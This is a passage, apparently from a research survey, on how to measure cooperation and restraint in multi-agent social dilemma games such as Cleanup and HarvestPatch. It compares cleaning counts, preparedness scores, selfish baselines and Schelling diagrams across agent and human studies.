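McKee and colleagues illustrate spacing in HarvestPatch with an agent that stays far from its companions and harvests a single patch sustainably. The owner of a territory in the commons game would fit the same description, and would also look restrained by a count of the last apples it spared. But it spared apples that only it could eat, and its companions lost time and had a worse place to feed as a result. Range has an advantage over distance because it describes one agent, but it can't separate these two cases either. Counting how often an agent fires at approaching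 companions could separate them, as could comparing the companions' returns with and without the agent present.

The payoffs also support this. Perolat and colleagues found that, late in training, players that used the beam earned higher returns than players that did not, however many others used it. The average return was highest when seven players did not use it, so selfish incentives pushed the group towards more exclusion than was good for it.

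In another experiment, all twelve agents could use the beam, and walls divided the map into regions. When each region had a single entrance, a few agents could shut the rest out, and returns became more unequal. The first agent to learn to hold a region took most of the reward for a long time. This advantage eventually faded on a map with equally rich regions, but where one region had denser apples, which grew back faster, the other agents never caught up. Adding entrances or removing the walls made the inequality disappear. The average distance between agents can therefore be large both when they divide the map fairly and when one agent holds the best part of it.

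### When people divide a commons

Among people, dividing up a resource can be a cooperative solution. In *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008), participants harvested a renewable resource on a shared screen in real time. Without communication, they rapidly depleted it. After talking face to face, groups informally agreed to divide up the space and harvest more slowly. Perolat and colleagues cite this experiment as a parallel to their result, but the people agreed on their boundaries, whereas the agent with the beam enforced its boundary on everyone else.

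Even when a group agrees to divide a resource, its members may not be acting out of concern for the group. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons* (Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues, 2008), groups of five harvested tokens that regrew faster next to other tokens. In the first round every group took all the tokens, in 82 seconds on average. Twenty groups then voted on whether to give each member a private plot covering a fifth of the screen. Each time someone took a token from a neighbour's plot, there would be a 10% chance that the computer caught and fined them. A yes vote cost 50 tokens, and the rule needed three votes to pass. Nine groups adopted it. In the next round their members collected 278 tokens each, compared with 178 in the other groups, and the resource lasted 290 seconds instead of 86.

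Most of those who paid for the plots said they wanted control of their own property or better results for themselves. Only 20% mentioned better results for the whole group. When the experimenters imposed the plots, groups did about as well as those that chose them, so the improvement did not depend on members wanting the rule.

The experimenters learned more about individuals after they removed the plots than while the plots were in place. People who had voted for the rule kept harvesting more slowly, and those who had voted against it took advantage and earned more. Inequality within these groups of players rose. The rule's supporters had also harvested less in the opening round, before anyone had a plot, so they may have been more restrained throughout or just slower with the arrow keys.

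Dividing up space is only one way to show restraint. *Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen et al., 2010) reports that groups allowed to talk planned when to harvest as well as where, and that a common plan was for everyone to wait for a set period while the resource regrew. People can wait like this while standing next to each other, so they can show restraint without keeping apart.

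Rules about place are easy to monitor. Janssen (2013), in *The Role of Information in Governing the Commons*, gives the example of Maine lobster fishers, who allocate permanent spots in a bay. Someone in the wrong spot is plainly breaking the rule, even if nobody saw them take anything. Spacing would therefore also be a useful convention for agents that see only a small area, but a purely self-interested agent could follow it because breaches are easy to spot and punish.

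### Comparing spacing with agents that have nothing to protect

To tell whether agents' spacing has anything to do with the stock, an experimenter needs to know how far apart they would stay if the stock needed no protection. The experimenter can find out by training agents on the same map and changing only the regrowth rule, so that an empty cell refills with a fixed chance however many apples surround it. No patch can die under this rule, so any distance these agents keep comes from competition, the beam or the layout of the map.

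The fixed chance should give each agent roughly as many apples as it gets in the ordinary game. If it makes apples plentiful, the agents will have less reason to compete and may crowd together, and the comparison will exaggerate how much of the spacing in HarvestPatch protects the stock.

Another option is to keep the rules and train agents to give little weight to future rewards. Learning algorithms usually multiply a reward by a discount factor for each step of delay. At the value of 0.99 that Perolat and colleagues normally used, an apple 20 steps away is worth 82% of an apple now. At 0.9, which they also tried, it is worth 12%. Agents trained at 0.9 have almost no reason to wait for regrowth, but they also have less reason to walk to a distant patch, so they may stay close together for reasons unrelated to the stock. Changing the growth rule therefore gives a cleaner comparison.

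Suppose the agents under test stay 16 moves apart on average, and agents on the map with fixed regrowth stay 15 apart. Then only one of the 16 moves could reflect protection of the stock, and even that might be self-interested, as it was for Perolat and colleagues' lone harvester. Comparing the agents under test with competent selfish agents trained in the ordinary game would show how much of that move is self-interested. If the selfish agents also stay 16 moves apart, the distance is no evidence that the agents under test care about anyone else's harvest.

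## How is contribution to a public good scored?

In HarvestPatch an agent helps the group by leaving something alone. In Cleanup it has to go to the river and work, and the usual score is the number of waste cells it cleans. Hughes and colleagues write *p<sub>i</sub>* for player *i*'s count in an episode and *P* for the group's total:

$$P = \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i$$

McKee and colleagues use the individual counts. Guo and colleagues use a similar count in *SocialJax* and treat a higher count as a sign of more cooperative behaviour.

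The score counts cells removed, not uses of the cleaning beam. One shot can remove more than one cell, and a shot fired outside the river adds nothing, which is sensible because it helps nobody and in most versions of the game carries no penalty. An agent choosing at random among Cleanup's nine actions would fire the beam about 110 times in a 1,000-step episode, wherever it stood. Counting shots would make it look like a keen contributor, but counting cells credits it only with the waste it hits by luck. In SocialJax, agents that learned only from their own reward still cleaned about 9 tiles while earning no reward, so a score of that size is weak evidence that an agent has learned to clean.

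Counting cells also misses failed attempts. If two agents aim at the same cell and one fires a step earlier, only the earlier one scores. To see what the agents were trying to do, an experimenter could log shots fired at waste as well as cells removed.

The supply of waste limits each agent's score. Under Hughes and colleagues' rules, about 500 new waste cells appear in an episode if the river never fills up, and the group can't clean more than these plus the waste present at the start. If one agent cleans 400 cells, the other four have little left to clean, and even one that would have done its share gets a low count. Because an agent's score depends on how much its companions clean, it is best to average the score over many randomly drawn groups.

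### Why equal counts can have unequal value

Suppose the river has 100 cells. Apples stop growing when waste covers 40 of them, and below that level each waste cell lowers the growth rate by a fortieth of its maximum. One group keeps the waste at about 35 cells throughout the episode, and another keeps it at about 5. To hold these levels, both groups have to remove waste as fast as it arrives, about one cell every two steps. Over 1,000 steps the first group cleans about 505 cells and the second about 535. The counts differ by 6%, but apples grow at an eighth of the maximum rate for the first group and seven eighths for the second.

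Almost all of that difference comes from 30 extra cells of waste that the second group removed early on. Measuring the waste left in the river would show this immediately. Guo and colleagues measure the state of the resource in Commons Harvest, but in Clean Up they count only the work done.

The effect of an individual agent's cleaning also depends on when it cleans, especially in SocialJax, where apple growth has a maximum rate. Apples grow faster as the river gets cleaner, until pollution falls to a lower threshold, after which further cleaning adds no growth. (The appendix labels the two thresholds the other way round, which would make apples grow faster in a dirtier river.) Suppose growth stops at 40 waste cells and reaches its maximum, 1.5 apples per step, at 10. Agent A cleans ten cells when the river has 10 waste cells, and agent B cleans ten when it has 40. Both score 10, although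 only B's cleaning makes apples grow faster.

If other agents then hold the river at its new level for the remaining 800 steps, A's work adds nothing, because growth was already at its maximum. B's work restarts growth at a third of the maximum rate, which gives the group about 400 more apples. But if nobody cleans afterwards, A's work is worth more. It delays the decline by 20 steps, which gives the group about 30 apples, while B's work gives it about 5 because the waste returns within 20 steps. The value of a cleaned cell therefore depends on the state of the river and on what the others do next, and the count of cleaned cells includes neither.

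When Guo and colleagues drew the Schelling diagram for Clean Up, they found that apples grew only if at least three agents cooperated. One or two agents could therefore clean for a whole episode, and get high cleaning counts, without making any apples grow.

Guo and colleagues' training results show a similar mismatch between tiles cleaned and return. Agents that all received the same reward cleaned about 110 tiles and earned a return of 970. Agents that gave each companion's reward half the weight of their own cleaned about 107 tiles and earned 1,780. Altruistic agents cleaned about 99 tiles and earned about 1,410. Guo and colleagues attribute the weaker result under a shared reward to the difficulty of learning from it, since an agent can hardly tell which of its own actions led to the reward and can benefit from others' work without contributing. The groups may also have cleaned at different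 times or harvested with different skill, but the tile count isn't enough to determine which.

An agent's cleaning could be scored by its effect on the other agents' rewards. *Should I tear down this wall?* (Kramár, Rabinowitz and colleagues, 2020) trained neural networks to predict every player's future reward from a snapshot of the game, then used the predictions to choose among edits to the snapshot, such as shifting the waste to another part of the river. The same method could estimate the benefit of an agent's cleaning by putting the waste back into the snapshot and measuring how far the others' predicted rewards fall. The estimate would probably be too noisy for single cells, since even shifting all the waste at step 325 changed the group's total by fewer than 30 apples on average, out of about 1,570. Estimating the effect of an agent's cleaning over a whole episode looks more feasible.

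### Behavioural preparedness

McKee and colleagues' second measure for Cleanup is based on when an agent goes to clean. Agents that follow their short-term incentives stay in the orchard until it is bare and only then go to the river. A steady supply of apples requires some agents to go earlier. McKee and colleagues use the term *behavioural preparedness* for the inclination to switch from harvesting to cleaning before the orchard is depleted. They measure it by counting the apples an agent can see each time it goes to clean, and averaging these counts over the episode.

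An agent that makes three trips, with 12, 8 and 10 apples in view, has a preparedness score of 10, the average. An agent that always waits until it sees no apples scores 0, even if it then cleans as many cells. The first agent gave up apples it could have eaten within a few steps, while the second had none in view to give up. Preparedness is therefore better evidence of a sacrifice than the count. Both measures were higher for agents with more built-in concern for others, and for preparedness this still held after McKee and colleagues controlled for the number of trips.

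Preparedness does not measure how much an agent cleans. An agent that goes to the river once, with 20 apples in view, scores higher than one that goes ten times with 10 apples in view each time. An agent that never goes has no score, so the average excludes the worst free-riders. The measure therefore needs to be reported with the cell count.

The number of apples in view also depends on things other than the agent's willingness to leave them. Because its view is limited, an agent that enters the river far from the orchard may see no apples, even if it has just left many behind. An agent with hard-working companions has more apples around it at all times, including when it leaves. The experimenter could correct for this by comparing the number of apples in view at departure with the number the agent usually sees while harvesting. Leaving with 8 in view is a sign of preparedness if the usual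 number is 3, but if it is 15, the agent may have waited until food was getting scarce.

### Measuring what the cleaner gives up

Two further measures are based on what the agent gives up by cleaning: the time it spends at the river, and the apples it would have collected in that time. Suppose agents A, B and C each clean 60 of the 400 cells their group cleans. A cleans when the orchard is almost bare and each harvester is collecting only 0.05 apples per step. B and C clean when each harvester is collecting 0.5 apples per step, and C has poor aim.

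| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells cleaned | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Share of the group's cleaning | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Steps spent at the river | 100 | 100 | 250 |
| Apples forgone | 5 | 50 | 125 |

The three agents are equal by raw count and by share. The share is useful for comparing versions of the game in which waste arrives at different rates, but it depends heavily on how much the other agents clean. If nobody else cleans, an agent that removes three cells of waste by accident has a share of 100%.

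Time given up separates C from the others only because C took longer, even though C helped the group no more than B did. It also treats A and B alike, although A left an empty orchard and B a full one. The number of apples forgone captures that difference and comes closest to what people usually mean by a sacrifice. It still makes C look the most generous, so it should be reported with the number of cells cleaned, which shows what the others gained.

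Apples forgone also has to be estimated, because the agent did not stay in the orchard. The table uses the average catch of the agents that did stay, but an extra harvester would have taken some of the apples they ate, so the true figure is probably lower. The estimate also leaves out the effect of the agent's cleaning on the orchard. If nobody else would have cleaned, an agent can end up with more apples by going to the river than by staying, in which case its apples forgone are an investment.

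### When a few agents do most of the cleaning

Hughes and colleagues made agents averse to earning more than their companions by reducing an agent's reward whenever it was ahead. The quickest way to reduce this loss was to clean, because cleaning grew more apples for the others. Groups of five such agents did well in Cleanup, but the work was uneven, with two agents consistently cleaning large amounts of waste.

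The rules favour this division of labour. Two agents can keep up with the waste, and every trip between the orchard and the river takes time in which an agent neither cleans nor eats. A group with two full-time cleaners therefore spends fewer steps walking than a group in which all five agents take turns.

The group total *P* does not show how the work is divided. Suppose a group of five agents cleans 400 cells per episode. Each agent may clean 80, or two may clean 200 each. Those two may be the same agents every time, or the pair may change from one episode to the next. If all five take equal turns, each still averages 80 cells over many episodes, as if they had cleaned equally in every episode. An experimenter therefore needs both the individual counts within each episode and their averages over episodes.

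McKee and colleagues found a more extreme split in populations where every agent had the same strong concern for others. They set this concern with Social Value Orientation (SVO), an angle for how an agent wants reward divided between itself and others, from 0 degrees (selfish) to 90 degrees (altruistic). In Cleanup, populations with every agent at 90 degrees earned a collective return of 564, while those with every agent at 0 or 45 degrees earned about nothing. But equality in the 90-degree populations was only 0.41 because, as in HarvestPatch, a small proportion of agents collected most of the reward.

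McKee and colleagues explain this as a way of resolving a conflict among altruists, in which every agent wants the others to have the apples but someone has to eat them. Most agents settled into supporting the group and a few into taking the reward, although all had the same built-in preference. An agent that never cleaned could therefore have the same SVO as one that cleaned constantly, but the contribution count would rank them at opposite ends.

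McKee and colleagues describe the specialists as also keeping their roles from group to group, however much the other members changed. This is inefficient because if 24 of 30 agents in a population only cleaned and 6 only harvested, about 30% of random groups of five would have no harvester, and the apples would go uneaten. Populations whose SVOs varied around an average of 75 degrees did much better in Cleanup, with a collective return of 1,939 and an equality of 0.87.

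A specialised cleaner is usually more prosocial in effect than the harvester it feeds, because its work produces apples for others while the harvester's eating benefits only the harvester. If each agent keeps what it picks, the cleaner is also more prosocial in the sense that it gives up reward to help others. Under a shared reward, both agents receive the same amount, so the cleaner gives up nothing, and the difference in their counts shows only which agent does which job.

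It is much less clear whether the cleaner has a more prosocial disposition. In the uniformly altruistic populations, all agents had the same preference for others' reward but had taken on different roles during training. Changing the group would give better evidence than the count. An experimenter could put the harvester in a group with no cleaners to see whether it starts cleaning, and put the cleaner in a group full of cleaners to see whether it starts harvesting. A harvester that starts cleaning when the river needs it seems at least as prosocial as a cleaner that keeps cleaning when four others are already doing so.

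### When agents differ in ability

The examples so far assume that all agents clean equally well. Suppose agent A's beam removes three cells per shot and agent B's removes one. If both clean 60 cells, A fires 20 shots and B fires 60, so they help the group equally but B works three times as long. If both fire 60 shots, A scores 180 and B scores 60 for the same effort.

Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, studied this kind of asymmetry in Harvest and in Coins, a two-player game in which taking a coin of the other player's colour makes that player lose points. In one version of Harvest, half the agents got 1.5 points per apple and the other half got 0.5, so the low-reward agents fell behind however they behaved. Training that penalised unequal rewards gave these agents a reason to defect, because it treated every difference in reward as a difference in cooperation.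 With the inequity aversion of Hughes and colleagues, they stopped moving altogether, and with SVO they aimed their beams at the high-reward agents, which narrowed the gap. The study did not test Cleanup, but the same problem applies there.

Demir and colleagues made two changes that could also apply to a contribution score. They compared each agent's reward with the lowest and highest rewards that agent had reached, and they gave a larger social weight to agents with more influence on the environment, which they compare to progressive taxation. The equivalent for cleaning would be to divide the number of cells an agent cleaned by the number it could have cleaned in the same time. If A could have cleaned 180 cells and B could have cleaned 60, and both cleaned 60, A would score a third and B would score 1.

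Scoring an agent's contribution as a fraction of its capacity requires an independent estimate of what it can do. The agent's own record is not enough, because an agent that has never cleaned more than five cells would appear to be working at full capacity whenever it cleaned five. It is also not obvious that every agent should work at the same fraction of its capacity. If A and B are equally good at picking apples but A is better at cleaning, the group does best when A cleans and B harvests. B's score would then be 0 however willing it was to clean. The weights in Demir and colleagues' method don't settle how much each agent should contribute, because the experimenter chooses them to suit the environment.

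### Paying or charging agents for cleaning

Selfish learners rarely discover cleaning in Cleanup, so some researchers reward them directly for it, which changes what a count of cleaning measures. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, gave agents 0.01 points for cleaning pollution, alongside the usual 1 point per apple. Agents took far longer to learn to clean without this reward, and he wanted to study their social behaviour once it had emerged. Kramár and colleagues used much larger rewards. They trained one policy with an extra point for each unit of waste it cleaned, which they called "prosocial", and another that lost a point per unit, which they called "antisocial". The two policies learned together in mixed groups of five, which eventually collected close to the maximum possible number of apples. By contrast, agents in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) lose a point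 with each shot.

The table shows what each rule does to an agent that fires 80 shots and cleans 60 cells, with 20 shots missing.

| Rule for cleaning | Points from cleaning |
|---|---|
| No payment or charge | 0 |
| 0.01 points for each cell cleaned | +0.6 |
| 1 extra point for each cell cleaned ("prosocial" policy) | +60 |
| 1 point lost for each cell cleaned ("antisocial" policy) | −60 |
| 1 point lost for each shot | −80 |

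Under Grupen's reward for cleaning, an agent has to clean a hundred times to earn as much as it gets from one apple. But when the orchard is bare, as at the start of an episode, any reward makes cleaning better than standing still. A selfish agent would then clean, so the number of times it cleans would be weak evidence of concern for others. Its preparedness would still be informative, because an agent that leaves a visible apple to clean a cell of waste loses almost a whole point.

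With Kramár and colleagues' reward for cleaning, even that evidence disappears. Removing a cell of waste earns the "prosocial" policy as much as collecting an apple, so it has no reason to prefer harvesting. About 500 cells of waste can arrive in an episode, while the average player in their groups collected about 314 apples, so cleaning could earn more reward than harvesting. The label describes the policy's effect on the group well enough, but it is misleading as a description of the policy's aim, because the reward depends on the waste removed and not on whether anyone gets to eat. An agent that had learned to maximise this reward would go on cleaning even if all the other players had left the game.

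Deducting points for each shot has the opposite effect. Under the 2026 rule, 60 cleaned cells indicate a larger immediate sacrifice than they would in the original game, because the agent lost points with every shot as well as giving up apples. A miss loses as many points as a hit, so the number of shots shows how many points the agent gave up, while the number of cleaned cells shows how much the group benefited. A low count of cleaned cells is also harder to interpret, because an agent that cares about the others may still stay in the orchard if it has learned that its shots often miss.

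## When do restraint and cleaning serve the agent's own interest?

Even when nobody rewards an agent for cleaning the river, it may gain by doing so, because more apples then grow and it can eat some of them. It may also gain by sparing the last apple in a patch. A high score is therefore evidence of concern for others only to the extent that a competent selfish agent, the self-interested baseline, would have scored lower in the same situation.

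Suppose we think an agent is equally likely to be prosocial or selfish, and then see it spare a last apple. If prosocial agents do this 95% of the time and selfish ones 90% of the time, the probability that it is prosocial rises only from 50% to 51%. If we instead see it clean the river in a situation where 80% of prosocial agents would clean and only 10% of selfish ones would, the probability rises from 50% to 89%.

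### When cleaning pays for a selfish agent

Suppose an agent that spends one step cleaning misses *c* apples that it would have picked, and its cleaning makes *m* more apples grow. If *n* harvesters share the new apples equally, and the agent is one of them once it returns to the orchard, its own share is *m*/*n*. A selfish agent gains by cleaning when

$$\frac{m}{n} > c .$$

If an agent misses *c* = 0.2 apples by cleaning, and its cleaning adds *m* = 2 apples shared equally among all harvesters, it breaks even in a group of 10. With 5 harvesters it gets back 0.4 apples and benefits from cleaning. With 20 it gets back only 0.1 and loses by cleaning, although the other 19 gain 1.9 apples between them. Cleaning is therefore a sacrifice in the group of 20, but in the group of 5 it shows only that the agent is competent.

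In the public goods game from the first section, the return *a* corresponds to *m*/(*nc*), which is 2 in the smaller group and 0.5 in the larger one, so only the larger group faces a dilemma.

The number of apples an agent misses by cleaning can also change with group size. If the orchard grows one apple per step and the harvesters eat each apple as it appears, 5 harvesters get 0.2 each per step, but 20 get only 0.05. An agent in the larger group then gives up 0.05 apples to gain 0.1, so it benefits from cleaning after all. In general, if the orchard grows *g* apples per step and the harvesters eat them all, an agent that leaves to clean gives up *g*/*n* and gains *m*/*n*, so it benefits when *m* > *g*, regardless of group size. Cleaning becomes a sacrifice in a larger group only if apples are plentiful enough that each agent's catch depends on its own speed.

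When the orchard is bare, *g* is zero, and any cleaning that restarts growth is in the agent's own interest. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes an example, a recording of seven agents trained in Clean Up on their own rewards alone. Three of them cleaned the river at the start of the episode, left when apples appeared, and went back only after pollution had stopped the apples from growing. A count of cleaned cells would include all of this cleaning, so selfish agents can score well above zero on it. Their behavioural preparedness, the number of apples in view when they left to clean, would be close to zero.

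The value of *m* also depends on what the other agents are about to do. If a companion always cleans once the waste reaches a certain level, an agent that cleans before then adds few apples and mostly does work the companion would have done. A selfish agent would stay in the orchard. An experimenter therefore can't calculate the selfish baseline from the rules of the game alone. A selfish agent would also stop cleaning near the end of the episode, when new apples no longer have time to grow.

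### When sparing the last apple pays

The same comparison applies to restraint. If one apple is left in the eight-cell patch from the section on distance, each of the seven empty cells refills with probability 0.005 per step, so the second apple takes about 29 steps to appear. The third takes about 8 more. From then on, the patch can supply its maximum of 0.25 apples per step.

An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 values that future supply at about 17 apples now, if hundreds of steps remain in the episode. A selfish agent with the patch to itself should therefore spare the last apple, since eating it yields only one. If five agents share the patch and all of them hold back, each can expect about 3.4 apples, so sparing the last one is still better. With 20 agents, each agent's share drops to about 0.9, and eating is slightly better. With a discount factor of 0.9, the whole future supply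 is worth about a twentieth of an apple, so even an agent alone on the patch would eat the last one.

These figures assume that the companions also hold back. The last apple has to survive about 29 steps before another grows nearby. If a greedy companion is feeding in the patch, the agent gets nothing from sparing that apple.

The lone harvester that Perolat and colleagues trained is the simplest evidence that selfish agents learn restraint. As they point out, a lone agent that strips its own supply could always do better by harvesting more sustainably, so learning pushes it that way. Its returns rose steadily during training, and it would get a high abstention score. When twelve agents learned together, at the worst point of training they emptied the orchard about halfway through the episode and collected less than half as many apples as they had when acting at random. The two experiments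 also used different maps.

*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* describes agents that trained on their own rewards in Commons Harvest, first alone and then with one more player at a time on the same map. With two, three or four players, the orchard stayed productive in all five training runs. With five to seven players it collapsed, because each harvester got the whole benefit of an apple but bore a smaller share of the lost regrowth. Restraint in a group of seven would therefore be much better evidence of concern for others than restraint in a group of four, which we should expect even from selfish agents.

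Even in a small group, restraint does not always serve an agent's own interest. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) tested Harvest with two agents that could stun each other. An agent that stunned its companion and harvested alone earned about 0.9 points per step, while its victim earned about −0.01. The selfish baseline therefore depends on both the number of agents and what they can do to each other.

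An agent can care somewhat about others and still harvest like a selfish one. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, the seven selfish agents continued training while the experimenters gradually increased the fraction of its reward that each agent shared with the others. The average collective reward in Commons Harvest was 208 when a companion's apple was worth a fifth as much to an agent as its own, 295 when it was worth a third as much, and 540 when it was worth two fifths as much. A low abstention score in such a group therefore doesn't rule out concern for others, which may be too weak to change what the agent does. Agents that had only ever played alone learned to cooperate with slightly less sharing than agents that had already learned to deplete the orchard together.

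### Reading the Schelling diagrams

Where the cooperators' curve in a Schelling diagram is higher than the defectors' curve, a selfish agent choosing between the two policies would cooperate, so cooperation there is not evidence of concern for others.

The most detailed figures for Cleanup come from human players. McKee, Hughes and colleagues (2021), in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups*, had groups of five people play the game. They counted a player as cooperating in an episode if the player spent at least 76 of its 2,000 steps cleaning, a cutoff that they chose with a statistical method for finding natural breaks in a distribution. The average number of apples collected at the two ends of the diagram was:

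| What the other four players did | Player cooperated | Player defected |
|---|---|---|
| All defected | 150.0 | 109.6 |
| All cooperated | 372.2 | 465.5 |

Cleaning earned a player about 40 more apples than free-riding when all its companions defected, but about 93 fewer when they all cleaned. In Hughes and colleagues' terms, the game has greed (an incentive to defect when others cooperate) but not fear (an incentive to defect when others defect).

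McKee and colleagues report that the 2018 diagram for learned agents in Cleanup also showed greed. *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that in the diagrams for both games, even exploited cooperators earn more than agents do when everyone defects. In Cleanup, this is because a group that never cleans earns nothing.

In Harvest, the same observation is weaker evidence about an individual's choice. A restrained agent with three restrained companions may earn more than it would if everyone were greedy, but might earn even more by becoming greedy itself. Comparing its reward with what it would earn if everyone were greedy shows whether its own restraint benefits it only when nobody else cooperates. Later diagrams for versions of Harvest show no gain from restraint even then. In *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social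 Dilemmas*, an agent earned more by defecting however many of its six companions cooperated. In *OpenSocialJax*, Guo and colleagues instructed copies of GPT-6-Luna, a language model, to cooperate or defect. Defectors earned more at every point in their Harvest diagram, while in their Cleanup diagram a lone cooperator earned more than a defector among defectors.

*Learning to Balance Altruism and Self-interest Based on Empathy in Mixed-Motive Games* (2024) groups Cleanup with the snowdrift game, where two drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift. Each would like the other to shovel but would rather shovel than stay stuck. If both are selfish, the stable outcome is that one shovels and the other waits. Selfish agents in Cleanup would probably divide in a similar way, with some cleaning and others free-riding, so the agent that cleans most in a group may be as selfish as the one that cleans least.

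Whether cleaning serves the agent's own interest depends on how many cleaners it takes to get apples growing. Du and colleagues call the smallest number of cooperators that leaves each of them better off than under universal defection the *minimum viable coalition size*. It was one for the people in McKee and colleagues' study. In the seven-player version of Clean Up in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas*, at least two agents had to clean at the same time to reduce the pollution at all. An agent that cleans alone in that version gets almost nothing back, so its cleaning is either a sacrifice or a mistake.

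How researchers construct the two policies limits what we can learn about selfishness from a diagram. Hughes and colleagues' Cleanup defectors could not clean. A selfish agent that could clean would do so when the orchard was bare, and would earn more than they did. The cooperators received a small share of the group's reward, which may have led them to clean more than was in their own interest. The self-interested baseline probably lies between the two policies, so neither curve shows it. The defectors in *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* were selfish agents free to take any action, which is closer to the baseline. They also cleaned the river, but the cooperators typically started at a lower level of pollution. This is a reason to give more weight to the pollution level at which an agent starts cleaning than to how much it cleans.

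In the human study, players chose how much to clean, so those who cleaned alone may also have differed from the others in skill. McKee and colleagues also fitted two regression lines, which give a rough estimate of how cleaning affected the number of apples collected. For each step a player cleaned above the group's average, the player collected 0.97 fewer apples relative to the group's average apple count. For each extra step in a group's average cleaning, its members each collected 3.69 more apples.

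If one member of a group of five cleans for one more step, the group's average rises by 0.2 steps, which adds 0.74 apples to every member's harvest. The cleaner also moves 0.8 steps further above the average, which reduces its harvest by 0.78 apples. Overall it loses only about 0.04 apples, while the other four gain about 3.7 between them. This assumes that the cleaning caused the differences in harvest, but groups that cleaned more may also have been better at picking apples. The 0.04 loss is also an average, since a lone cleaner gains and a fifth cleaner loses.

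### Companions that reciprocate

Cleaning can also serve an agent's own interest by leading other agents to clean. Suppose each step an agent spends cleaning leads its companions to clean for *k* more steps in total. The agent's share of the extra apples is then (1 + *k*)*m*/*n*. In the example with 20 harvesters, cleaning returned 0.1 apples to the agent, which missed 0.2 apples by cleaning. If two companions each clean for one more step as a result, the agent gets 0.3 apples back, so a selfish agent should clean.

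Eccles and colleagues trained agents in this situation in groups of five. Each group had one selfish agent, the innovator, and four imitators, which lost reward when they were more or less helpful than the innovator. In the *metric-matching* version, the experimenters chose how to measure helpfulness. In Harvest they used the count of neighbouring apples, and in Cleanup they used a running count of the steps on which an agent removed waste, with older steps counting for less.

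In the other version, each imitator learned its own measure with a *niceness network*. The network makes two predictions of the imitator's future reward. The first, *V*, is based on the innovator's situation, and the second, *Q*, also takes into account the action that the innovator chose. The niceness of an action *a* in situation *s* is the difference:

$$n(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$$

If the imitator could expect 10 points before the innovator acted, and 10.3 once the innovator had cleaned some waste, the cleaning has a niceness of 0.3. Eccles and colleagues tested the network in the game of Coins, where taking a coin of the other player's colour harms that player. The network gave this action an average niceness of −0.35, and gave values very close to zero to taking a coin of one's own colour (−0.004) and to taking none (0.007).

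In Cleanup, groups with either kind of imitator cleaned much more and collected many more apples than groups of selfish agents. The niceness version came close to the metric-matching one, although its imitators had to learn which actions were helpful. In a typical episode, the innovator went to the river from time to time and several imitators joined it. Eccles and colleagues also trained a network to predict the agents' actions and used it to estimate how strongly each agent influenced the others. With metric matching, the innovator's influence on an imitator was 0.97, against 0.30 in the other direction. With niceness networks, these values were 0.35 and 0.21, and the influence between selfish agents was 0.27. The niceness version therefore produced much weaker reciprocity, but enough to make cleaning worthwhile.

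The innovator would have had a high cleaning count even though it learned only from the apples it ate. When Eccles and colleagues put several copies of a trained innovator together, without imitators, and let them continue learning, contributions and collective reward quickly fell. This shows that the imitators had been sustaining the innovator's cooperation. An innovator with a fixed policy might keep cleaning in a new group even if cleaning no longer increased its own reward, but this experiment didn't test that.

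### Being identifiable

People also clean more when others can see who is doing the work. McKee and colleagues recruited 120 participants in 24 groups of five, and each group played seven episodes in an identifiable condition and seven in an anonymous one. Half the groups started with each condition. In the identifiable condition, every player had a different colour, and bars on the screen showed how much each of them had cleaned. In the anonymous condition, the other players all looked the same, and participants saw only their own bar. Participants earned half a penny per point.

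| | Steps of cleaning per group | Collective return |
|---|---|---|
| People, identifiable | 396 | 1,227 |
| People, anonymous | 337 | 982 |
| Learned agents, identifiable | 422 | 604 |
| Learned agents, anonymous | 299 | 339 |

The same people cleaned about 18% more when they were identifiable, so that extra cleaning reflects the conditions and not a difference in disposition. They also reported caring more about what others thought of their cleaning, averaging 4.03 on a seven-point scale compared with 1.82 when anonymous. But most of the cleaning continued when they were anonymous. They may have kept cleaning out of concern for others, or because they had noticed that it gave them more apples.

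Reputation may explain only part of the difference. The bars and colours also made it easier to see whose turn it was to clean, and groups took turns more regularly in the identifiable condition. McKee and colleagues estimate that turn-taking accounts for about 71 of the 245 additional points. Some participants may also have been willing to clean as long as others did, which the bars let them check.

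The learned agents in the table had a built-in concern for reputation. Each lost reward when its recent cleaning fell below its group's average, and lost much less when it rose above. In the anonymous condition, an agent received information only about the cleaning of agents within nine cells. These penalties did not depend on how many apples the others ate, so the agents cleaned the river a lot to avoid falling behind rather than to benefit their companions.

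### Is it enough that cooperation pays?

An agent's reasons for restraint may seem unimportant in practice. People look after fisheries partly because rules and neighbours make it in their interest to do so, and someone who puts an agent into a shared environment wants the resource to last either way. Incentives can also be a more reliable basis for cooperation than concern for others. Hughes and colleagues found that agents averse to earning more than their companions were easy to exploit, and that cooperation required nearly the whole group to share the aversion.

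An agent's score is a good predictor of its later behaviour as long as the incentives stay the same, meaning that it always plays in groups of the same size, with companions that reciprocate and the same penalties for greed. A designer who controls the environment may be able to guarantee these conditions, and then has little need to know whether the agent cares about others.

The prediction can fail when the partners change, as it did for the innovators once their imitators were gone. It can also fail even if no rule or sanction is removed. The selfish harvesters kept Commons Harvest productive in a group of four, but depleted it after more players joined and the harvesters had adapted to the larger group.

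Sanctions can also hide changes in an agent. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports how models trained on rewards for a group's collective result played a public goods game at successive points in training. When players could punish one another, the smaller model, Avalon-M1-Mini, contributed 94–97% of its endowment throughout. Without punishment, its average contribution peaked at 81% at step 100, fell to 31% by step 150, and had only partly recovered by step 200.

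The fall doesn't show that the model had become more selfish, since an agent may also hold back because it expects others to. *Avalon-M1* reports a similar decline in a stag hunt, a game in which players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can choose a smaller guaranteed payoff instead. The share of agents that chose the stag fell from 98% to 56%. In their written reasoning, the agents cited the safety of the guaranteed payoff more often, but they didn't cite self-interest more often.

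## Can lack of skill look like prosociality, or hide it?

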